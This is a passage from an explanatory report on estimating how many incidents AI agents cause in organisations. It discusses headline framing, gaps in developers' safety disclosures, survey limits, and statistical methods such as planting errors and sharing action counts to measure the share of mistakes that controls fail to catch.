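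In the worked example, each organisation averages 1.46 incidents a year. If incidents occur at random, 77% of organisations will have at least one in a given year (1 − e^−1.46). The same figures could therefore support either the headline "77% of companies hit by AI agent incidents" or "one incident in 2.5 million actions".

A company that sells security products has a reason to prefer the first headline. It can raise the number without inventing anything by counting suspected incidents and near misses, or by surveying its own customers, some of whom became customers after an incident. Companies that sell or use agents have an incentive to keep incidents quiet. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents. That is a reason to check their choice of cases, though they made their own headline number much smaller by separating harm from demonstrations.

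Developers could supply some of the missing inputs, such as error rates and the share of dangerous actions their safeguards catch, but most publish very little. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of the 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 items. Safety items made up 18% of all the information they looked for but 59% of the information that was missing.

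| What Staufer and colleagues found | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Safety document specific to the agent | 4 |
| No published results from internal safety tests | 25 |
| No information on outside testing | 23 |
| No documented safeguards against harmful actions | 9 |

The gaps were largest for agents sold to businesses, which lacked 66% of the safety items, compared with 44% for chat products. These agents matter most for a forecast about companies.

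A blank entry in the index doesn't prove that a developer did no testing. Staufer and colleagues used only public information, and developers may show their test results to customers privately. The index describes products as of 31 December 2025, so some developers may have published more since. But only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check their entries.

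Customers may also know little about their own controls. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 21% of companies said they had a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte didn't publish the wording of the question or a definition of "mature", so one respondent might have meant a written policy and another a system that blocks dangerous actions.

Deloitte compares the 21% of companies with mature governance in 2025 with its 74% forecast for agent use in 2027, under the heading "AI agents are scaling faster than the guardrails". At the time of the survey, 23% of companies were making at least moderate use of agents, almost the same as the share with mature governance. These may not be the same companies, though, so anywhere from none to 91% of those users could have had mature governance.

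Incentives probably distort the figure in both directions. Leaders have reason to rate their own controls highly, while Deloitte benefits from a low number. In the report's interviews, some leaders said they had discovered AI models running in live systems without any formal oversight, which is more worrying than the percentage.

### How to show that controls work

A company can measure the share of mistakes not caught by planting some of its own. For example, a shop could add 200 deliberately wrong refunds to its normal review process over a few months, while blocking the payments. If reviewers caught 170, the share not caught would be 15%, give or take 5 percentage points. This test is much better evidence than a policy document, provided the reviewers don't know which refunds are fake and the planted errors resemble real ones.

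Testing whether an agent finishes its tasks isn't enough to estimate the harm it causes. Singapore's AI safety institute reports that when it and its South Korean counterpart tested agents on 12 realistic office tasks, the agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled data in the process.

The share of actions that are wrong is harder to measure because errors are rare. If *n* independent actions contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 irreversible actions are wrong, a company would have to check 30,000 of them and find no errors. Each organisation in the example takes 80 irreversible actions a day, so collecting that many would take more than a year, and the supplier might replace the model several times in that period.

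All 1,000 organisations together take that many irreversible actions in about nine hours. Companies could therefore learn much faster by sharing their results, as long as they reported the number of actions along with the number of errors. Incident reports alone would not be enough. Kumar and colleagues point to NASA's long-running voluntary reporting system for aviation safety problems, which still can't show how common those problems are.

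The best evidence that a safeguard reduces harm would come from switching it on for randomly chosen agents and comparing their incident rate with that of the other agents. Few companies would leave a payment system unprotected for an experiment, but they could compare two safeguards they already consider acceptable.

### The expert review's conclusions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not estimate how many incidents agents cause, but its conclusions bear on every input except the irreversible share. Its experts found that AI systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025, which lowers the share of actions that go wrong. They found that companies had greatly increased their use of AI as a result, which raises the number of organisations and actions. They consider agents riskier than other AI systems partly because people have fewer chances to step in, which raises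 the share of errors that are not caught.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that no combination of methods yet provides the reliability that critical uses require. Agents have improved since then, but companies tend to give better agents more work. If agents made half as many errors per action and took ten times as many actions, they would cause five times as many incidents.
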